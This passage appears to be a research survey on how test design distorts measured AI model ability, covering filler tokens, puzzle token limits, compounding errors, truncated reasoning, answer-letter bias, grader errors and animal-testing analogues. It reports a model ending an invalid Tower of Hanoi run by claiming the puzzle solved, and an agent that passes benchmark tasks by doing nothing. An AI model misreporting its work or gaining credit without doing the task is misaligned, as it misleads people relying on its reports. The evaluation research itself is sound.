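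When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, both numbers were still present but the total was missing, so it had recalled the two facts but failed to add them. A direct-answer score can't distinguish this from a failure to recall, since both produce a wrong number.

The researchers also tried to recover the numbers without knowing what to look for. They gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 50 tokens that stood out most at the dots, without the question or the answer. Sonnet named the right intermediate values for 82 to 94 per cent of the questions that the first model had answered correctly. On DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the full list but only 36 per cent with the numbers alone, so it was using element names in the list to choose among the numbers.

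A readable number may still play no part in the answer, so Brauer and colleagues tested this by copying a model's stored results from one question into another. At each position, a model stores intermediate results that later positions can use. For example, one question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and another for tungsten's atomic number plus 93 (167). They would run both, copy what the model had stored at the dots in the tungsten question into the Mozart question, and see whether the answer moved towards 167.

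Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the answer to the other question typically rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. On the equations, the other answer rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it 6 per cent of the time. In a further 28 per cent of cases, the transplant changed the model's answer to something else.

Another version of the transplant copied only some of the filler dots. On the two-fact sums, the first number was readable at 12 of the 53 positions. Copying only those 12 produced 93 per cent of the shift from copying all 53, whereas copying the other 41 had little effect.

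The transplants show that the contents of the dots influence the answer, but those contents seldom determine it alone. This makes sense because the model can still read the question directly, and it got 54 per cent of the one-fact sums right without any dots. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with intermediate values that are easy to name, so their method might miss a plan or a vague preference.

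### Filler that breaks the answer, and filler that can't see the question

Baherwani and colleagues tested a wider range of models and fillers, with 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi, animal names and the word "pause" repeated. Their tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 points, excluding models whose reasoning the researchers couldn't fully suppress. The next table shows some of the changes when the filler was the numbers 1 to 100 and the prompt contained ten solved examples.

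| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11.2 points | +10.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.7 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.8 | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.6 | +5.7 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | −3.0 |

A tester who tried only nested arithmetic on DeepSeek V3.2 would have concluded that it can't use filler. The examples in the prompt also affect the result. When Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers without any examples, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler lowered its accuracy at one of the lengths tested. With ten examples, all 17 raised it. The kinds that lowered accuracy most without examples tended to raise it most with them.

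Filler can also invalidate a test. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6 per cent of multiplications right with ten examples and no filler. Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, but names of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost nothing because the model produced long passages of text instead of short answers. Replacing a quarter of the Fibonacci numbers with animal names was enough to make replies so long that the server timed out. These low scores don't measure whether the model can multiply, because the filler disrupted its replies, much as making a rat poke its nose into a trough during a delay may disrupt its memory.

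Filler can also disrupt performance in less obvious ways. Adding ten counting numbers as filler lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 14 points on a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, although the same filler helped it on mathematics.

So far, the natural explanation for the gains is that the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-235B by blocking the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question. The position that produces the answer could still read the question and the filler.

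With no examples in the prompt, the model got 57.3 per cent of multiplications right without filler and 60.9 per cent with counting numbers as filler. With the block in place, it still got 60.7 per cent. The filler also raised the probability of the correct answer by about as much with the block as without it.

If the filler positions can't attend to the question, the model computes the same thing there for every multiplication, so the result can't include a partial product or anything else about the two numbers. The gain in this setting must come from something else. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention over the prompt, or that the answer's position in the text may matter.

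This shows that work on the question isn't the only cause of gains from filler, but it may still be one of them. The gain was under four points, in one model on one task. In other models, Brauer and colleagues found values belonging to particular questions at the dots, and moving those values changed the answers. Opus 4.5 also gained 8.9 points on multiplication when the filler came after the question, but only 1.6 when it came before the model had read the question. But putting the filler first also moves the question closer to the answer, so that comparison changes two things at once. Preventing the filler tokens from attending to the question on DeepSeek V3's equations would better test how much of the 30-point gain comes from work on the question.

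*F* − *D* and *R* − *F* therefore don't divide the benefit of reasoning cleanly. *F* − *D* combines extra computation on the question, side effects of having more text and any damage to the format, and it also depends on the choice of filler. *R* − *F* is affected by all of this, and it includes both the content of the written tokens and the extra depth they provide.

### What a direct-answer score measures

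A correct direct answer is good evidence that the model can do the task without writing out the steps, provided that the tester has confirmed it wrote none and has ruled out guessing and memorised answers. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task this way. DeepSeek V3 solved 31 per cent of the equations directly and 61 per cent after a row of dots, with no reasoning visible in the transcript in either case. So the direct-answer score is a minimum for what a model can do without written reasoning, and it can be far below the maximum.

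Someone who needs a model's maximum score, such as a safety tester measuring how much it can work out without written reasoning, should try several kinds and lengths of filler, with and without examples. The best of 17 settings may score highest partly by luck, so the final figure should come from questions that weren't used to choose the setting.

The score also doesn't show how much a model knows or how well it reasons when free to write. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) studied models that must choose an answer in one run, built from either a plain version of Qwen3.5 or one that had learned to think before answering. On one set of questions, the version with reasoning training got 50 per cent correct against the plain version's 70 at 4 billion parameters, and 71 against 76 at 9 billion. It evidently needed to write to use what it had learned about reasoning, so ranking models by their direct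 answers could put the better reasoner last.

How much this matters depends on the task. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which covers 14 models on 20 sets of questions, reports that direct answers to MMLU's exam questions were almost as accurate as answers with written reasoning, unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. Forbidding written reasoning therefore makes little difference to accuracy on most of MMLU, but on mathematics, tests with and without it measure quite different things.

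The gap is also closing from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra, answering without written reasoning, got 89 per cent on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5.5 had scored 64. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles, it got 92 per cent against 28. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model fails half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough, because the model got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the calculation had to add ten hypothetical longer ones on which it was assumed to score zero. But the scores are high enough that forbidding written reasoning no longer makes a model likely to fail a test.

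## When writing out the steps lowers the score

So far, writing before the answer has mostly raised scores, but it can also make a model fail a task it is able to do. The steps may use up the output length the tester allows, one mistake may make everything after it wrong, or reasoning in words may lead the model away from a quick judgement that was right.

In June 2025 researchers at Apple set off a public dispute about the first two of these problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that can grow longer while the rules stay the same:

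- In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on one of three pegs. The model must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours. They must swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
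- In Blocks World, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with and without reasoning, allowing up to 64,000 tokens. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had to list every move, and a program checked the list in order. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but past a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. On Tower of Hanoi, scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models also started to write less, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how these models reason.

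### Does the answer fit?

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests had measured how much a model could write. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player must move the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

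Lawsen counted about 10 tokens per move. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks takes 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit. Thirteen disks take 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, so the limit would cut off even a perfect answer. A model that wrote the full list once in its reasoning and again as its answer would exceed the limit at 12 disks.

Some models also stopped early to keep the answer short. Lawsen quotes an output from another person's repeat of the test: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." The checker marks such an answer wrong even if every move listed is right.

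River Crossing had a worse flaw. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a score of zero on those versions is not evidence about the model's ability.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. The models used fewer than 5,000 tokens, while listing the moves would have taken about 328,000. Lawsen reports very high accuracy, but from only a few trials.

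The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, however, because that puzzle takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4 per cent of the limit. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models inaccurately estimate how many tokens they can use.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move usually came early. With eight disks it came around move 40 or 50, and with ten disks within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves. This is a good reply, because a model that stops to save space would leave moves out, not make an illegal one. They removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the unsolvable river crossings. They also pointed out that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 trips.

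A correct program for Tower of Hanoi may not be impressive, since solutions are probably common in training data. The program is evidence that a model can state the method, while a correct list of moves is evidence that it can carry the method out. A model may be able to state the method without being able to carry it out.

Asking for a few moves at a time keeps a model from running out of space for its answer. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro this way, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so lack of space did not cause the failures.

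The length of an answer is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. In River Crossing tests that used only solvable puzzles, the same model reliably solved 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle takes 197 trips but almost no working out, because one routine solves it: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and nobody leaves their own agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, few sequences work.

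### One slip in a thousand moves

A model that solves Tower of Hanoi in stages can still get any move wrong. Suppose it gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting *t* moves in a row right is *p*ᵗ. The shortest ten-disk solution takes 1,023 moves, so at 99.9 per cent per move, the chance of getting them all right is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36 per cent.

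| Disks | Moves | Perfect answers at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

This formula fits some of Apple's results well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to about 99.3 per cent accuracy per move. At that rate it should solve about 3 per cent with nine disks, and Shojaee and colleagues reported that it collapsed at nine. The formula also predicts early mistakes. At 99.3 per cent per move, half of all attempts go wrong within about 100 moves, however many disks there are.

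A constant accuracy per move does not fit all the results. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with 10.

A sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence about how a model reasons. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested nine puzzles on models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and still found abrupt drops in accuracy. They argue that a model following a real algorithm should get worse gradually, whereas one relying on rough patterns should fail abruptly. But in Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that follows the right algorithm with a small, steady error rate will also fail abruptly. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula for the puzzle.

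Newer models also avoid some of the earlier failures. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds on Blocks World and that its reasoning grows in proportion to the plan's complexity.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy, asked for one move at a time, and tested each position repeatedly to see where mistakes occurred. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was no higher than 8 per cent at any position. On Checker Jumping, it was almost always right at most positions but wrong more than half the time at a few.

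The constant-error formula can be badly wrong in such a case. The checkers puzzle takes 195 moves with thirteen checkers on each side. If a model always gets 194 of them right and one wrong, its average accuracy is 99.5 per cent. The formula then predicts success in 37 per cent of attempts, although the model fails every time.

In most of its mistakes on the checkers, o4-mini picked the right move and then miscopied the board, for example by leaving one "R" out of a long row of them. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help. If it does, the notation is an auxiliary demand that accounts for part of the failure.

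Mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next are easier to deal with. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning, solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In each call, they gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one more move. The software discarded badly formatted or very long replies and repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes.

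If the only rival is a single wrong answer, the chance that it wins the vote is

(1 − *p*)³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³).

If each answer is 99.9 per cent accurate, voting reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move. That makes a perfect run of 1,048,575 moves very likely, and the system did get every move right. Voting doesn't help with the hard positions in Checker Jumping, because the same wrong board keeps winning the vote. Pushkin and Abbé had more success by asking for eight moves at a time from several nearby positions and comparing the results. With 12 checkers a side, this raised o4-mini's success rate to 56 per cent, from 16 per cent with voting alone.

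The whole system produced the 20-disk result, since the prompt supplied the method and software did the voting. But the result shows that a model can make every move of a puzzle it could not finish in one long answer.

### Mistakes that make the next one likelier

*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. Its first illegal move is move 23, and every later move starts from an invalid position. The output continues for another 40 moves and ends with a claim that the puzzle is solved, 64 moves short of the minimum.

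In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier mistakes also make a model less accurate at each new step. They gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or recall anything, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

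Without written reasoning, the larger models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, had the right total less than half the time. A model with a steady 99 per cent accuracy per turn would still have made no mistakes 86 per cent of the time after 15 turns, so accuracy per turn was falling as the conversation went on.

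Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Larger models coped better with length, and very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 remained almost perfect when the history was fully correct. Their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

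Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reward training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. It may also be that the software removes old reasoning from the conversation, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation.

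Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn, even though each written step was another chance to make a mistake. When Sinha and colleagues named many words at once, large models that had to answer directly couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If mistakes are independent and never corrected, GPT-5's figure implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Addition is a favourable case, because a model can add the numbers in any order.

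### When the quick answer was better

People sometimes do worse when they put their thinking into words. In an experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people who described a face were worse at recognising it afterwards. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in models.

In one task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. Half of the new strings did, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The others differed from a valid string by one letter.

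| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

A test that required reasoning would have hidden most of GPT-4o's advantage over guessing. On a smaller set, GPT-4o scored 94 per cent when answering directly, while OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 57.7 per cent. The 36.3-point gap is between two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of it.

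Liu and colleagues found that written reasoning hurt performance on two other kinds of task. All six image-reading models they tested did worse at picking out a face from five similar ones. When models had to learn labels that followed a simple rule with exceptions, they needed up to 331 per cent more rounds of practice if they reasoned. A likely explanation is that models writing out their reasoning rely more on what is easy to put into words, such as a neat rule, than on details that are hard to describe.

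Reasoning does not always lower a model's score on tasks where thinking in words harms people's performance. Liu and colleagues also tested three such tasks on which they expected models to differ from people, and reasoning did no harm on any of them. It helped on one, which involved weighing many features of several options, perhaps because the whole description stays available to the model.

These results are from 2024 models, and current ones may not lose accuracy in the same way. *BrainBench* (2026) hints that some still might. On its questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 47 per cent, while the much older GPT-4o Mini scored 73. But the two models differ in far more than reasoning, and on questions that invite a false assumption, GPT-4o Mini scored only 7 per cent while Claude Opus with reasoning scored 87. To settle this, someone would need to run Liu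 and colleagues' tasks on a current model with and without reasoning.

### Stopped before the answer

Many tests limit how much a model may write and count an unfinished answer as wrong. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a model that can't answer the question from one that has found the answer but is still writing when it reaches the limit. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) separates these cases by stopping models partway through their reasoning and checking which option they favoured.

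Carlon and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on 500 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, most with ten options, and stopped any run that reached 512 tokens. The model finished with a correct answer on 18.2 per cent of the questions. When they also counted the answers from the stopped runs, accuracy was 59.7 per cent. Marking unfinished runs as wrong would have missed more than two thirds of the correct answers. Most of these did not depend on the reasoning, since the model got 50.4 per cent right without any reasoning in a related run.

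The same distinction matters when a developer claims to have made a model more efficient. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize an early, usable answer. The share of runs that had finished correctly by 512 tokens rose by 13.8 points, but accuracy across all runs, including those stopped at that limit, rose by only 3.8. The instruction mainly made the model finish sooner. Among pairs of runs where neither had finished, accuracy still rose by 2.7 points, so the unfinished reasoning also improved slightly.

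They also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. They compared finished answers at low or medium effort with high-effort runs stopped at the same length. The lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate, but high effort could reach higher accuracy when allowed to finish. A test with a tight length limit may therefore rank the settings in the wrong order for anyone who can let the model finish.

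An answer taken from a stopped run may differ from the one the model would have given if it had finished. Wrong early answers often had a high probability, so a tester can't rely on keeping only high-probability answers. Comparing only the runs still going at a late cut-off is also misleading, because those runs tend to be on the hardest questions.

### Changes to scoring

Testers can avoid some errors by checking beforehand that every puzzle has a solution and that a correct answer fits within the token limit with room for drafts. They should then record whether each run finished, reached the limit or stopped early on its own. Where there is a limit, Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting the share of runs that finish correctly in time separately from the accuracy of answers taken when a run stops. They also recommend reporting differences among unfinished runs and the probability the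 model assigned to the correct answer.

Long tasks need a score for single steps as well as one for the whole task. A tester can start the model from many correct positions and ask for the next move, which keeps earlier mistakes out of the text and reveals any position where the model always fails. A tester can also ask for only part of the solution. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi prompt that supplies the rule and asks for the first 30 moves. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, a model would get all 30 right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the full list of 1,023. The score for the whole task still matters to anyone who needs the full list, because one illegal move makes it useless to them.

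For tasks that depend on quick judgement, the tester should run the same model on the same questions with and without reasoning, and report both scores. Giving credit whenever either answer is right would be a mistake, because a model that guesses independently both times on a two-option question will be right at least once in 75 per cent of cases.

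## Can a default response explain the score?

A default response, such as always going left or always choosing option B, earns marks whenever it happens to match the answer key. A subject can also lose marks by sticking to the default on questions it could have answered correctly.

### Always left, or left then right

Animals often favour one side in choice tests. Every miniature pig in *Comparing interspecific socio-communicative skills of socialized juvenile dogs and miniature pigs* developed a side preference during a test of whether it would follow a person's cue, and all but three kept it in the next session. In *Concept learning and the use of three common psychophysical paradigms*, three of four archerfish significantly favoured one side in a delayed matching task. If the correct choice is on each side equally often, an animal that chooses by side alone is right half the time.

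Kangas and Branch (2008), in *Empirical Validation of a Procedure to Correct Position and Stimulus Biases*, note that occasional food can maintain side habits in matching tasks, so being right half the time can be enough to sustain a habit of always choosing the same side. They tested a correction procedure to remove these habits. Blough's repetition of failed trials was a similar safeguard, because after an error, a bird that always pecked left got no more food until it pecked the right-hand key.

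Counterbalancing prevents a subject from scoring above chance by habit. *Aniracetam does not improve working memory in neurologically healthy pigeons* describes a matching task with a red or green sample between a red disc and a green disc. Each of the four possible layouts appeared 16 times in a 64-trial session. A pigeon that always pecked left, or always pecked red, would be correct on 32 trials.

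Balanced positions don't protect against an animal that switches sides after every trial, because a random order may happen to switch in the same way. Gellermann (1933), in *Chance orders of alternating stimuli in visual discrimination experiments*, therefore set five rules for the order of trials. Jadoul, Duengen and Ravignani (2023), in *PyGellermann*, extended them to sessions of any length and gave examples of sequences that break them. For ten trials, with A and B as the correct choices, the rules are:

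| Rule | A sequence that breaks it |
|---|---|
| A and B are correct equally often | ABBAABABAA |
| Neither is correct more than three times in a row | BAAAABBBAB |
| Each is correct at least twice in each half | AAABABBBAB |
| The correct choice switches at most five times | ABABBBAABA |
| Alternating (ABAB or AABB) scores close to 50 per cent | ABBBABAAAB |

The last sequence has five As and five Bs, but an animal that alternated, starting with A, would get eight of the ten right. That score would often pass, since experimenters often count a task as learned at 70 per cent correct, as Jadoul and colleagues point out. Gellermann limited the switches because an animal might respond to whether the stimuli had changed sides since the last trial.

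But the rules make the order more predictable. After three As, for example, the next correct choice must be B. In *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure*, Herrera and Treviño (2015) simulated a chooser that ignored the stimuli and favoured whichever side had recently paid. In most of the settings they tried, the chooser made more long runs of choices on one side when the order was limited to runs of three than when it was fully random. Real animals may not choose this way.

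### A habit that appears after a delay

A habit can also favour one answer regardless of which side that answer is on. Fetterman (2000), in *Biases in pigeon working memory*, repeated much of Blough's experiment with five pigeons. Each bird saw a light that was steady or flickering for four seconds, then had to peck a key of one colour for steady and another for flickering. After a flickering light, the birds as a group were still above chance with a 12-second delay, but after a steady light, four of the five were at or below chance within two seconds.

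A bird that had forgotten the sample and always pecked the flicker key would be right after every flicker and wrong after every steady light, so the flicker trials alone might suggest a memory lasting 12 seconds. The scores below chance point to a habit of this kind, since forgetting alone would lower accuracy only to 50 per cent. Fetterman could not look for the same pattern in the 1959 experiment because Blough had not recorded accuracy separately for each sample.

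A default response can also be part of a correct solution. Suppose a vertical bar is correct after red, and a horizontal bar after green or blue. A pigeon could learn "vertical after red, otherwise horizontal" and remember only whether it had seen red. If it forgot this during a delay, it should choose the horizontal bar, so it should do so more often as delays grew longer. Pinto and Queiroz (2024), in *Exploring boundary conditions of the single-code/default strategy in pigeons*, tested eight pigeons for this pattern on a task with three samples. Only one showed it, and that bird had learned the task fastest, in ten sessions. Its high score before delays were introduced was genuine, but may have depended on remembering one colour instead of three.

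In *Sample-stimulus discriminability and sensitivity to reinforcement in delayed matching to sample*, Jones and White (1992) estimated memory and habit separately in five pigeons while varying both the delay and how often a correct red or green choice brought food.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory, the usual method for this, distinguishes sensitivity (how well a subject tells two cases apart) from response bias (how inclined it is to give one answer whatever the case).

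Suppose a subject should say yes when a signal is present and no when it is absent. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of signal trials on which the subject says yes. The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of the other trials on which it says yes.

The theory assumes that each trial gives the subject some evidence, and that the subject says yes when the amount of evidence passes a threshold. Across trials, the amount follows one bell curve when there is a signal and another of the same width when there isn't. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the centres, so a negative *c* means the subject leans towards yes.

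Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Then

*H* = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*) and *F* = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*).

The inverse of Φ, written *z*, turns a share back into a distance. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Applying it to both equations and solving them gives

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2.

Here are two invented subjects:

| | Subject A | Subject B |
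|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 60% | 30% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of *H* and 1 − *F*) | 65% | 70% |
| *d*′ | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| *c* | −0.77 | 0 |

A test with only signal trials would show A ahead by 90 per cent to 70, but B's balanced accuracy is five points higher. Their *d*′ values are almost the same, so they tell the cases apart about equally well, and A merely says yes more readily. If A moved its threshold to the midpoint, its balanced accuracy would rise to about 70 per cent, like B's.

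If a subject never misses, *z*(*H*) is infinite, so researchers commonly add half a response to each count and one trial to each total. More seriously, the two curves may differ in width, and then *d*′ changes with the threshold. If the widths are equal, plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) gives a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on telling facts from falsehoods over 168,000 trials. For models trained to follow instructions, the slope was between 0.52 and 0.63, compared with about 0.80 for human recognition memory. A modest difference in *d*′ between two models could therefore still come from bias.

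One check is to change the bias on purpose. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes models judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The experimenters swapped the order of the two answers, or told the model that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts came from AI. If the theory fits, these changes should change *c* but not *d*′.

### Favourite letters

Language models have habits like those of the pigs and pigeons. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the MMLU exam questions four times, moving every correct answer to A, then to B, C and D. A model with no preference for any letter should score the same each time. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's highest and lowest scores with its built-in reasoning mode off.

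| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five solved examples | Written steps | Written steps, five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Larger models mostly had smaller gaps, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost no gap with its reasoning mode on. The tendency toward a default response is weaker in English than in other languages. When models wrote out their steps, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 points in Arabic.

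For most of these models, the gap was larger when they answered directly. Removing the written steps can therefore also strengthen a model's habit of choosing a particular letter. Some of the accuracy a model gains from reasoning may come from weakening this habit, even if the steps contribute nothing else.

A large gap doesn't mean the ordinary score is too high. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and picks B for the other 40. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, it gets ten of the 40 right and scores 70, the same as it would on average by guessing at random on those 40. It would score 100 if every correct answer were B and 60 if every one were A. When the answers are evenly spread, then, defaulting to B doesn't change the expected score as long as the model does it only where it would otherwise guess at random. The default lowers the score if it also overrides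 a weak preference for the right answer.

An uneven answer key is a bigger problem, and models now write many test questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when writing multiple-choice questions, Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B. Nearly all the models underused D. If 35 per cent of the answers were at B, the model in the example would score 74 instead of 70. A test that one model wrote might therefore favour another with the same tendency, though a model's tendency when writing questions need not match its tendency when answering them.

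Researchers disagree about whether models prefer a particular letter or a particular position in the list. When *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* removed the letters, the correct answers shifted towards first place, which suggests that both matter, at least when models write questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, warns that asking for written reasoning doesn't eliminate the bias. It recommends changing the order of the options as the only workable remedy when a tester can see only the model's text. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since written reasoning shrank most of the gaps but didn't close them.

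### The answer that the grader reads

Some tests take the model's answer from its probabilities for the first token of the reply, counting whichever of A, B, C and D is most likely. This is quick, but a model trained for conversation may be about to begin with "Sure" or "The answer is", in which case the test compares letters that the model wasn't going to start with.

In *My Answer is C* (2024), the letter chosen this way differed from the written answer in 51.4 per cent of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, and accuracy on MMLU was 34.9 per cent, compared with 41.0 for the written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a larger drop for Gemma-7b-Inst, from 50.8 per cent to 30.2, but almost none for a Mistral model. These are old, small models. The method also assigns a letter to every refusal, so a tester can't tell when the model would have declined to answer.

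Grading the written answer poses a different problem because software has to find the answer in the text. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer, and graded the replies with fixed text-matching rules. They compared these grades with those from a language model that agreed with human graders 97.5 per cent of the time.

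On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points under the rules and fell almost 18 places. Nearly all of this loss occurred when the software compared the answer it had found with the key. A model that adds an explanation after the letter can fail an exact match. On open mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B got the format wrong more than 60 per cent of the time and lost 30.4 points. The losses didn't follow ability or size in any simple way. Llama-3 8B lost 23.3 points on multiple choice, while the 70B version lost 1.1.

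Fixed rules can also misread correct answers in other languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a math-grading program that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. The program would read the German answer "1.000", meaning one thousand, as 1.

More careful rules can make these errors rare. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that the software could not extract an answer from only 1.5 per cent of 345,600 multiple-choice replies. A language model isn't always a safer grader. In the same study, the model grader gave too much credit on these questions, so the researchers went back to matching the answer letter. A tester can find errors in both directions by reading samples of the replies marked wrong and those marked right.

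### Credit for doing nothing

τ-bench tests whether agents can handle customers' requests while following a company's rules. An agent that stopped without taking any action passed 38 per cent of its airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35 per cent. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found this when they audited ten popular tests for agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

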